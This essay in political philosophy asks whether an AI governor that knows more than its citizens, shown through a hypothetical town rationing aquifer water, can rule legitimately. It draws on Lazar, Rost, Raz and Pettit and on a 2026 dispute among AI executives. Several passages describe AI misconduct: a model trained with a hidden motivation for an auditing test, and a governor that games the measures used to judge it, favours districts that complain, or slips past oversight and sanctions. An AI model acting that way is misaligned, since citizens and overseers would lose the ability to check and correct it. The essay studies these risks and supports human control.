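# When an AI governor knows more than its citizens: information asymmetry and legitimacy

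## What the governor can see and the citizens cannot

An AI governor is an AI system that sets or enforces rules binding on a population. A system that only advises the people who make the rules does not count, however closely they follow its advice. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), a work of political philosophy, uses a similar definition of governing: settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. By that definition, software already does some governing, since agencies use it to allocate welfare and social media companies use it to police what people may post.

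Citizens governed by an AI will often know less than it does about the matters it decides. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and they call whatever the less-informed party cannot observe directly private information. Neither is unique to AI. Stiglitz (1999), in *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse*, a lecture he gave as chief economist of the World Bank, compared officials to the managers of a firm, who know far more about its markets and prospects than the shareholders do. Both relationships have agency problems, meaning that the better-informed side can act against the interests of the people it ought to serve. Shareholders can sell their shares, but citizens typically have no such exit, so Stiglitz thought they had to rely on voice, meaning informed public argument about what the government is doing.

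Whether a governor with this advantage can be legitimate depends partly on what "legitimate" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, from a normative one. Descriptive, or perceived, legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, which surveys and experiments can measure. Normative legitimacy is having that right, whatever people believe. A governor can have either without the other. It might ration water fairly and on sound evidence and still strike everyone as a tyrant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without a comprehensible justification look arbitrary even when they are correct. A governor might also be popular and have no right to rule. Lazar's test for normative legitimacy includes a publicity requirement, under which members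 of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority.

### A town on an aquifer

A hypothetical town draws all its water from one aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock. An AI governor reads the aquifer's level each year, knows the rule for how it refills, and has the authority to ration water. Residents see only their taps and their water bills.

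The chance of a dry year is 0.3, whatever the year before was like. A wet year adds 10 units of water to the aquifer and a dry year adds 2. The town uses 8 units a year, or 5 under rationing. Next year's level is this year's level plus the refill minus the use. If the level drops below 10, the wells fail.

| Level now | Rationing | After a wet year | After a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | no | 16 | 8 (wells fail) |
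| 14 | yes | 19 | 11 |
| 17 | no | 19 | 11 |
| 17 | yes | 22 | 14 |

At a level of 14, there is a 0.3 chance that wells will fail without rationing and no chance with it. At 17, the wells will survive the coming year with or without rationing.

Suppose the governor rations water. If the residents or their elected council vote to lift the rationing, that is an override, a decision by citizens or their delegates to block, reverse or replace an act of the governor. The governor would have shown deference if it had waited for their approval before acting. Posting the water level on the town's website is disclosure, which makes information about the system or the governor available to citizens in general. In an audit, someone with special access inspects and reports a verdict to people without that access. For example, the town might send a hydrologist to inspect the wells and the governor's software,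 and she might report that the rationing was justified. The residents would then have her verdict but still not know the water level.

Overrides can extend beyond a single ruling. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a hypothetical authority far more capable than any human institution, and assumes from the start that humans keep the power to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.

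### Five gaps

The residents lack several different things, and supplying one of them may do little for the rest.

The most obvious thing the governor can see and citizens cannot is the current state of the water supply. A resident whose tap runs normally cannot tell whether the level is 14 or 17, and so cannot tell whether rationing is prudent or could have waited. A dial in the town square showing the level would fix this.

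Now suppose the dial reads 14, but the residents believe that even a dry year adds 5 units. By their arithmetic, the worst case without rationing is 14 + 5 − 8 = 11, so they conclude that the wells are safe and vote to lift the restriction. They know the current state but are wrong about the rules that turn one state into the next. Knowing the level has, if anything, made them more confident in their mistake. Stiglitz said that voters need to know what alternatives were available and what the results might have been, and knowing the possible results requires knowing the rules.

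Even if the governor's rules are published, citizens may not be able to tell what its objective is. A governor might ration water to protect the wells or to cut the electricity bill for pumping. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function, or what it is trying to achieve, from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the behaviour, even when the environment is fully known. One of them assigns the same reward to everything, which makes every possible act optimal.

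Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward an agent pursues stays ambiguous even to an observer with perfect information about its optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not help. For a class of problems in which the agent's choices keep some randomness, they found that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience.

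In the town, "sufficiently different" is a demanding requirement. At a level of 17 the wells are safe for the year, but a patient governor that wants to protect them may still ration, just as the governor that cares about the pumping bill would. Two dry years in a row have a chance of 0.09, and if the town uses water freely in the first, the level falls to 11, and then to 8 even with rationing in the second. At 40 the wells could survive five dry years in a row without rationing, so only the governor that cares about the pumping bill would still restrict water, but the residents may wait a long time for the level to get that high.

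Suppose the residents learn the objective anyway, and it is the benign one. The governor then rations water on the east side of town but not the west, though rationing either side would have saved the same 3 units. The objective does not determine which side to ration, so something else determined the choice, and the residents cannot see what it was. The governor may give a reason, such as leaking pipes in the east, but the residents have to decide how much to trust it.

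Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. It describes a simple check, which is to replace a step in the reasoning with its negation and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the governor writes that it will cut off supply to the east because the pipes there leak. If that step is changed to say the pipes do not leak and the governor still cuts off the east, the leaks were not the reason.

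Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps matter by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise would allow. With extended reasoning switched on, the smallest model was on course for the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, so much of the reasoning that followed did not decide the answer. These were small models doing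 mathematics, which is a different sort of task from ruling on water pipes, but it is hard to see why the text would be a better guide to which steps mattered in a ruling, where no answer key exists.

A governor that rations water needs meters, and meters also reveal things about the citizens themselves. *Non-intrusive hourly occupancy detection in residential buildings* presents an algorithm that uses smart water meter data to detect whether anyone is at home. When checked against Danish households, it was highly accurate for daily presence and reliable for absences longer than three hours. The study then applied it to data from more than 2,600 homes. Electricity meters are at least as revealing. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit considered an Illinois city's new meters, which took thousands of readings a month, enough to predict which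 appliances a household owned and when it used them. Residents could not opt out, and the city kept the data for up to three years. The court held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one.

A town could publish its water level, its refill rule, its governor's objective and the reasons for every ruling, and residents would still not know that the governor can tell when they are on holiday. Publishing the household data would be a bad remedy, because neighbours could then tell too. The town can instead narrow the gap by showing each household its own record and by collecting less data.

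### Secret, complex, inscrutable

Lazar gives three sources of opacity in computational systems. The first is secrecy. A US company sold courts COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and kept the algorithm as its intellectual property. The second is complexity. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page description of risks, but a reader of both would still struggle to say whether a given effect came from the training data, the later fine-tuning or the filters around the finished product. The third is inscrutability. A machine-learning model may weigh billions of relations among variables, with jumps and reversals where a person would expect a smooth curve, and even its builders may be unable to say why it works.

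The town could have any of these problems. The vendor might treat the refill rule as a trade secret. Every component, including the meters, the pump controller and the billing software, might be public, but nobody might understand how the whole system works. Or the governor might forecast dry years with a neural network that is usually right, though nobody can explain why.

Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility matters more for legitimacy. Reasoning is opaque, in his narrower sense, when people lack the access or tools to read it but could follow it if someone disclosed it. It is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read but not incomprehensible, because a diligent reader can get through it. COMPAS is Rost's example of opacity without incomprehensibility, since it is a simple statistical model that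 is legally protected from disclosure. Even so, by Rost's account, the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016) could not compel the company to disclose how the model worked. The court let judges continue using it in sentencing, with mandatory warnings about its limits.

Secrecy belongs on the opacity side of this line, and so does most complexity. Inscrutability could fall on either side, and often nobody can tell which by looking. Philosophers of science met a version of this problem earlier, with computer simulations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* starts from two definitions by Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know everything relevant about it at that time, and essentially opaque if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys concluded that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody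 can check every step. San Pedro replies that opacity comes in degrees and varies with the person and what they have learned so far.

Humphreys' standard seems too strict for politics. The town's refill rule fits in one sentence, yet no resident could check a million-year computer simulation of it by hand. This wouldn't deprive residents of anything they need. Under Rost's own criterion, which is more useful here, the inaccessible part matters only if it stops citizens from judging whether a decision was acceptable.

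Some reasoning that looks incomprehensible has turned out to be merely opaque. AlphaZero is a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers extracted concepts from its internal representations, kept those that were absent from human games and that another AI could learn, and gave example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better on such positions after studying the examples. The sample was tiny, and the method was limited to concepts of a mathematically simple kind. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case for a superintelligent governor, because its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform. The chess result suggests that part of such an advantage may be teachable. But since the grandmasters were among the best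 players alive, perhaps only a handful of specialists could follow a governor's reasoning. An audit could then work where disclosure to the whole town would not.

### What publication can close, and what needs tools

Publication can close the gap between what the governor and its citizens know about the state. It can do the same for the rules if they are written down and secrecy is the only obstacle, and it can tell residents what data the governor holds on them. It helps less with the objective. A developer can publish the goal it trained the system to pursue, but Rost points to research on trained systems that end up with a different one. Citizens or their auditors need instruments to learn the objective and the reasons behind particular acts.

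Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such instrument, which turns a language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, into readable text. To test the tool, the company trained a model to have a hidden motivation and set an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in fewer than 3% without it. The company warns that the tool's explanations can be wrong and sometimes include invented details.

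*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reported a worse result on a harder test. It collected cases where a model had done something unexpected and asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including the autoencoder, didn't help the agent any more than the transcript alone did. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The two findings are compatible if such tools are better at detecting one strong motive that somebody planted than at identifying which of many ordinary influences changed a decision.

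Experiments did work for Karvonen and colleagues. Google's Gemma model misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. The town could test its governor the same way by swapping the names of the two districts, leaving the pipes as they are, and running the decision thirty times to see who loses their water. It could also give the governor a simulated aquifer at 40 and watch whether it still rations. Neither experiment explains the governor's internal workings, and both require a copy of the governor that citizens or their auditor can run, which is much more access than a published document provides.

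Some of the gap may remain regardless. If the reasoning behind a ruling really is incomprehensible, no tool will let residents follow it, although they might still learn which inputs drive it. And if two objectives agree in every situation anyone thinks to test, no one will be able to tell which one the governor is pursuing until a case arises where they call for different rulings.

### The governor's model and the aquifer

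So far we have assumed that the governor knows the level and the rule. How it could know them depends on which of two settings it works in.

In a simulated world, the state is whatever numbers the computer has stored. A governor with access to the simulation internals (the full state, the transition rules, the parameters and the random draws) can read the facts directly. If it can read the draws ahead of time, it knows whether next year will be dry, rather than only the 0.3 probability. The inhabitants see only what the designers pass on to them, and the designers can restrict the governor as well. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy in which an AI planner sets income taxes for AI workers and every actor observes only part of the world. The planner can see trades but not how skilled a worker is. Zheng and colleagues caution that their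 results are not meant for any real economy.

A real government can't look up the true state of the system it governs. It may rely on a policy model, which forecasts the effects of possible rules, or on a digital twin, a model of a specific physical system that operators keep updating with measurements. Wells measure an aquifer at only a few points, for example, and the model estimates the rest, so a governor that knows everything about its model may still be wrong about the aquifer.

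In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) checked a forecast of water levels in two river basins in central Arizona. The model's maker had calibrated it on about 40 years of records, ending in 1964, and used it to predict the next ten years. Measurements from 77 wells showed that the model had overstated the fall in water levels by an average of 73 feet. A large error in the assumed amount of pumping could explain that bias, but it could not fully explain where the errors occurred. Konikow suspected faults in the model itself, such as its treatment of a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional. A governor acting on that forecast would have imposed rationing to prepare for a far steeper decline than the one that occurred.

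Citizens with full access to the model would have made the same mistake about the water, so disclosure can close the information gap between them and the governor without correcting the error. A good fit to past records is also weak evidence that a model is right. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, used three case histories to show that calibration does not yield a unique solution, since several different aquifers could have produced the same measurements. They concluded that scientists can test and invalidate such models but never prove them. A year later, in *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) objected to the word "validated" itself because the public hears it as "correct". In *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the US Geological Survey recommends the more modest practice of continuing to measure in the field and periodically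 re-evaluating the model.

### What the citizens know and the governor does not

Citizens also have private information. The pumping error in Arizona was an error about what people would do. How much water a town will draw over the next decade depends on what its farmers intend to plant and which families intend to leave, and well sensors can't measure those intentions.

The governor can try to infer what residents want from their behaviour, but it faces the same ambiguity that residents face when they try to infer its objective from its acts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses mathematically how different preferences can fit the same behaviour. It adds that the real relation between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. For example, two households might each use three times the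 average amount of water, one to run a dialysis machine and the other to top up a swimming pool. Their meters may show the same total, and a governor that knows to the hour when both families are home may still cut off the wrong one. It could ask them, but the family with the pool has a reason to give a vague answer.

Values are even harder for the governor to learn. When the aquifer is at level 14, the governor can calculate a 0.3 chance that wells will fail if the taps stay open for another year. It cannot tell from the aquifer whether a summer of watered gardens is worth that risk, and quite a few residents will not have decided either.

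## Whether legitimate rule requires that citizens know

The governor in the example could keep the town's wells running for ten years without showing anyone the water level. Lazar thinks the residents would still have grounds for complaint, and his argument starts with power rather than information.

For Lazar, A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options and attitudes and B can't do the same to A. He considers such power suspect until somebody justifies it, because it conflicts with three values. It exposes B to the risk of wrongful interference, and it puts people who should be equals into a hierarchy. When one party holds it over everyone else, the community also no longer runs its own affairs. Good results can outweigh these objections only if nobody could have achieved something comparable by less objectionable means, and even then something regrettable remains.

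So to be legitimate in the broad normative sense, the governor must also use its power in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls proper authority. Procedural legitimacy requires a narrow remit, clear rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment, a chance to see the evidence and answer it, and some way to challenge rulings and eventually replace the ruler. Proper authority comes from democratic authorisation, which competence can't replace.

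Lazar argues that neither is possible unless the governed can tell that they have it. Residents can't hold the governor to its limits if they don't know when it has broken them. He also makes a bolder claim about equality. Social relations, he argues, consist partly in how people understand them, so someone who can't tell whether others treat her as an equal does not stand in an equal relation to them. That seems too strong. An employee whose salary matches her colleagues' has equal pay even if the company keeps salaries secret, though she has no assurance of it and no way to notice if it changes. But Lazar doesn't need the bolder claim, because accountability already requires publicity.

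Lazar bases his case for authority on a comparison with consent. If people don't know what they are agreeing to, they have arguably not consented, and they can't withdraw permission without knowing whether it is still in force. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop, but she can't prove that she is a constable. Lazar thinks that she has given you no reason to obey, and that the town has failed to authorise her at all.

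The last step is from publicity to explanation, because citizens can determine that power is legitimate only if the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them. Lazar thinks the powerful owe this explanation mainly to the whole political community, and only secondarily to the household that lost its water. They must be able to explain on demand, often at the level of the whole system, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they don't have to explain every ruling to everyone.

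This is less technical than it sounds. Australia's Robodebt system sent thousands of people notices that they had to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system was averaging people's incomes, which Lazar says it should not have done. Finding this out did not require inspecting a neural network. The town's governor would have to publish its rationing rule and show that the rule uses the gauge readings and not, say, residents' browsing histories. It would have to show that the rule treats two districts in the same condition alike, and that a tiny change in one reading would not affect which of them goes short. It would also need a record of who set it up and which vote authorised them.

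Criminal juries in England and the United States give no reasons for their verdicts, and few people think this alone makes the verdicts illegitimate. The public knows how the court chose the jurors, what evidence they heard and what law the judge told them to apply. This knowledge is fairly close to what Lazar asks for.

### Kant's test and Rawls's public reason

Immanuel Kant proposed a precursor to this requirement in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not publicly declare the principle behind it. He reasoned that if a plan can work only in secret, because everyone would oppose it if it were announced, it must threaten them unjustly. A governor that cuts off whichever district complains least would fail the test, since that district's residents would start complaining once they learned of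 the policy.

Kant saw that passing the publicity test proves little, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. If nobody could switch the governor off, it could announce on the town's website that it plans to favour the west side, and then do so. Publicity protects people only when they can act on what they learn, which is presumably why Lazar lists contestability alongside it.

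John Rawls moved the focus to the kind of reasons a government gives. As Rost summarises his principle, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and those who use that power must justify it by public reason, meaning reasons accessible to every citizen. Rawls applied this to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it might not cover one summer's rationing order, but it would cover the decision to put an AI in charge of the water. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he also told citizens not to rest such arguments on elaborate economic theories that are in dispute, and a contested groundwater model seems similar.

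Lazar cares how a decision actually came about, whereas Rawls cares whether an acceptable justification for it exists. Suppose the governor cut off water to the east side to save on pumping, and a clerk later noticed that the pipes there leak. The leaks might justify the decision even though they played no part in it. Lazar thinks it probably matters more that the real reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them, than that nobody could reasonably reject them.

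### Does a good enough governor owe an explanation?

Many people would choose a medical treatment that works over one that doctors can explain, and they might feel the same about a water supply. Lazar replies that this reasoning would also excuse a wise dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow. He says the medical case is so persuasive because trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. He thinks these conditions are often missing when someone governs by computer. For example, if a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will ever learn what the defendant would have done if released.

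The town falls in between. Anyone with a gauge can check whether the wells came close to failing, so an accurate governor that can't explain itself may be tolerable on that narrow question, but no instrument measures whether the right people were left short of water.

Another objection is that humans can't explain themselves either, since their stated reasons are often made up afterwards. Lazar thinks this is too gloomy about people, but his main answer is that he wants a different kind of explanation. An official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her without explaining her private motives, and an AI system could do the same.

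Lazar concedes more to the worry about gaming. If the town published exactly which meter patterns trigger an inspection, the owners of illegal pools would learn how to avoid inspection. He proposes explaining such things to citizens' representatives in a secure setting, as a military should when it uses AI against an enemy. This is sensible, but it weakens the publicity requirement considerably, because most residents would then be trusting a representative's word. They may find it easier to judge whether she is independent than whether the governor is sound, but the requirement now depends on that judgement.

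Lazar also considers whether people who use a company's digital services have agreed to its rules. He doubts that this helps, because consent counts only if there is a reasonable alternative, and opting out of the digital world is too burdensome to be one. The town's residents would find it even harder to do without their only aquifer.

### The case for the informed ruler

The opposing argument bases legitimacy on results. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation in choosing who rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving citizens' problems (Engel 2026, *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Defenders of the European Union developed the idea of output legitimacy to answer the complaint that voters have too little control over its institutions.

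Engel and colleagues tested whether people value influence for its own sake or for the results it brings. Participants did a tedious task for money and owed a 30% tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They were willing to pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one they could influence, and they paid more when their influence was greater. But most also believed, correctly, that other participants would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel and colleagues conclude that participants wanted influence mainly to get the outcome they preferred. This is evidence about what people value, not about who has the right to rule. Someone who wants a vote only for the results still has reason to keep it if the results might get worse.

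Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is a more careful version of the case. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The residents already have reason not to drain the wells, but none of them can see how close they are to doing so, so they could do better by obeying the governor. As Rost points out, they wouldn't have to understand its reasoning, only to assess its track record.

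Residents may be able to judge an AI governor by its track record without knowing its reasoning, but they need much of its data. Suppose the governor rations water whenever the level is 14. There is a 0.7 chance that the year is wet, in which case the level would have been a comfortable 16 without rationing. Seven in ten of these orders will therefore look needless afterwards, though all of them were prudent. A second governor that rations every year to save on pumping will have at least as few well failures, so anyone who only counts failures will rate it just as highly. To tell the two governors apart, residents need to know the water level at the time of each order and the refill rule, so that they can work out what would have happened without rationing.

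A powerful governor can also make its own record less reliable as evidence. According to Rost, its interventions change the conditions it works in, so it is hard to say how things would have gone without it, and its superior models let it anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. If the town judges its governor by the number of complaints, the governor can spare the neighbourhoods that complain. A better measure may not solve this, because Rost thinks a far more capable governor may be the only one able to tell whether a measure still tracks what people value. He still considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI governor, and notes that people routinely evaluate central banks and public health authorities, which also change the conditions they work in.

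Even a perfect record may not give a governor the right to rule. David Estlund, a political philosopher, calls the inference from superior knowledge to legitimate authority the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician may know best what you should eat and still have no right to control your meals. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher 2016) sets out the reasoning that Estlund opposes. We can judge political procedures by certain outcomes, some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes, and so procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold most of the authority. Estlund objects that a procedure must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can understand, and rule by experts may not be. Danaher adds that the experts need not be a permanent elite. They may know better about only a few decisions, and only for a while, which fits a governor that knows only about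 water.

I don't think the fallacy defeats Raz's argument, because he bases authority on whether obeying helps people act on their own reasons better than they otherwise would, not on the ruler's knowledge. In later work he added a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Your diet doesn't meet the second condition, but managing an aquifer plausibly does. One household's restraint achieves little if the neighbours keep their sprinklers on, so somebody has to issue a binding rule.

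An elected council could read the AI governor's forecasts and then vote on what to do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court separated advice from decisions in a similar way in *Loomis*, when it held that COMPAS risk scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this separation lasts only while the humans can form their own judgement. A council with no independent way to check the forecasts would probably approve whatever the governor sent it.

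A further defence of democracy against an informed ruler is that it can produce better results. Hélène Landemore, another political philosopher, argues that a cognitively diverse group deliberating together can outperform individual experts. Residents do know things about their own needs that no sensor picks up. Rost worries that Landemore's argument compares human groups with human experts, and nobody has shown that it extends to a very different kind of mind.

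### Benevolence without a way to object

Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican freedom, would object to the governor even if it never made a mistake. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they use it. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if a kind master never harms him. A state can coerce people without dominating them, but only if they share control over it equally. A benevolent governor that citizens cannot effectively contest therefore dominates them.

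A right of appeal may not be enough. A household on the east side can appeal against losing its water, but it has little to say at the hearing unless it can find out that rationing the west would have saved the same 3 units.

Lazar also wants power to be contestable, but he rejects Pettit's definition of freedom. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to eliminate every possibility of domination, and that the idea of non-domination combines concerns that explain more when separated. He counts the risk of wrongful interference as a threat to liberty, and treats equality and self-determination separately. The disagreement matters if the governor becomes more reliable, because Lazar's objection about liberty then weakens towards nothing, leaving his objections about equality and self-determination, while Pettit's objection about liberty remains just as strong. I find Lazar's version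 more convincing, since it can explain why residents might reasonably fear an erratic governor more than a steady one when neither is answerable to them.

Rost points to a difficulty for Pettit's remedy. Republicans usually respond to domination by narrowing a mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing officials. If citizens can't contest the governor because it is so much more capable than they are, these institutional reforms don't remove the cause.

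### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's argument applies even when humans remain in charge. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system. He concentrates on whether people can understand the basis for the decisions, and sets aside the familiar privacy complaint that such systems collect data covertly. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

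Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can't find anything unless the software plots their route. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could follow the details. He fears that a series of attractive improvements will gradually make public decisions hard to follow in the same way.

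Danaher argues that it is not enough for people to understand a system's purpose. Taxpayers who know only that a program picks out likely evaders cannot scrutinise the factors it relies on, and coercing them on the basis of those factors fails to respect them as moral equals. He accepts that designers could in principle build more comprehensible systems, but expects secrecy, complexity and inscrutability, which Lazar also lists as obstacles, to make this very difficult. He does not think the involvement of human programmers solves the problem, because citizens would then be ruled by the programmers.

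Lazar's account offers a way to resist Danaher's conclusion, though it wasn't written as a reply to him. If citizens need to know the rules, the evidence, the treatment of like cases and the people responsible, then a system can be too complex for anyone to follow in detail and still be open enough to count as legitimate. The town can swap the districts' names and run its governor again to learn whether it discriminates between them. This tells residents more than the system's general purpose, which was Danaher's minimum, without requiring them to understand its full mechanism, which he didn't demand.

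It is only a partial answer. Lazar himself compares reliance on opaque models to living by a horoscope. Someone who follows an astrologer and happens to prosper is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Explanation also does not meet the other half of Danaher's requirement, because residents could fully understand every ruling and still take no part in making it.

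Any loss of comprehension has to be weighed against the benefits of these systems, and Danaher doesn't conclude that people should remove them. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they might be less prone to the prejudices of human officials, although he warns that programmers can build those prejudices in. He considers ways to keep humans involved, from mandatory human review to merging people with machines. He doubts that any one of them would be enough, though some combination might be.

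### Three checks that may fail together

Rost asks what happens to ordinary accountability when the governor is far more capable than its overseers. He evaluates any proposal to put an AI in a governing role on six dimensions:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system or shut it down
- non-domination
- subsidiarity, meaning that it handles only what lower levels of government can't
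- institutional resilience, meaning that its failure would not bring down everything else

He treats each as a necessary condition and concludes that a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience, but he thinks those on legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory.

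He divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. Central banks show how these work when the gap in expertise is moderate. They publish minutes and hold press conferences, and their heads must testify before the legislature and can be denied reappointment by politicians. A bank can be weak on one of these and strong on the others. If its minutes are uninformative, legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor about inflation, and replace her if they dislike the answers.

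Rost argues that disclosure, testimony and punishment all become less effective when the overseen party far exceeds its overseers. The overseers can't follow what it discloses or evaluate its testimony. They might still have the power to punish it, but they wouldn't know when to, and it might find a way around the punishment.

It is easy to underestimate how much protection is lost when several checks depend on the same ability. Suppose three checks each catch half of all abuses. If they are independent, one abuse in eight gets past all three. If they all depend on a single ability that the overseers either have or lack, half of all abuses get past them.

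One weakness in Rost's claim is that it is nearly true by definition, since he calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the governor well enough to sustain these mechanisms. The claim leaves open how large the gap must be for the mechanisms to fail, and whether they fail suddenly or gradually.

Rost has superior intelligence in mind, but the claim also holds for an advantage in data, as long as the governor controls every source of evidence about its own performance. The governor in the town might be no cleverer than its council and simply own the only gauge. The three checks can still fail together, because no one can verify the governor's published reports, the council can't catch it in a false answer, and nobody knows whether it deserves to be replaced.

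The difference is how easily people can repair the damage. If the town drills one monitoring well of its own, it restores all three checks, because the council already knows how to read a gauge and do the subtraction. With a governor whose reasoning is incomprehensible, the council could learn the water level from a second gauge, but that might not help it judge the ruling.

Central banks also know a lot that legislators don't, including confidential information about the commercial banks they supervise. But in the United States and Britain, separate statistical agencies measure consumer prices, so a central bank that misses its inflation target can't hide the miss by adjusting the index. I suspect this explains why the checks are separate at least as well as the modest gap in expertise does.

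COMPAS supports the same reading. The algorithm stayed secret, but ProPublica journalists compared people's scores with their later arrests and reported substantial racial disparities. Later research cited by Rost found that the tool predicted no better than untrained volunteers given minimal information. Outsiders could evaluate the results because the company didn't own the records. Judges kept using the tool, though, so outside evidence makes accountability possible but doesn't guarantee it.

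### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), said that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She described an argument from results, that if AI becomes clearly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, insisting on human control makes no sense and may even be wrong. Its proponents compare this to self-driving cars, which people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

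Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He added that people will often want to keep control for themselves, including where an AI would decide better. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

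Rivals had already spoken out, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recounts that he had also addressed the argument from results. He said that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch".

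Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover to AI the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only his own views, he describes how competition could lead to a handover. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to AI, and so do the owners of every other company. Such a handover would fail Lazar's test of authority whatever its results, because nobody would have authorised it.

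Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions, but that even if they were right, no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". His argument is very close to Lazar's reply about the wise dictator.

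He said the article confused governance with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view is "mixed". He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. In Newsweek, Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that Axios stood by its report and observed that Altman's position and Amodei's sound alike.

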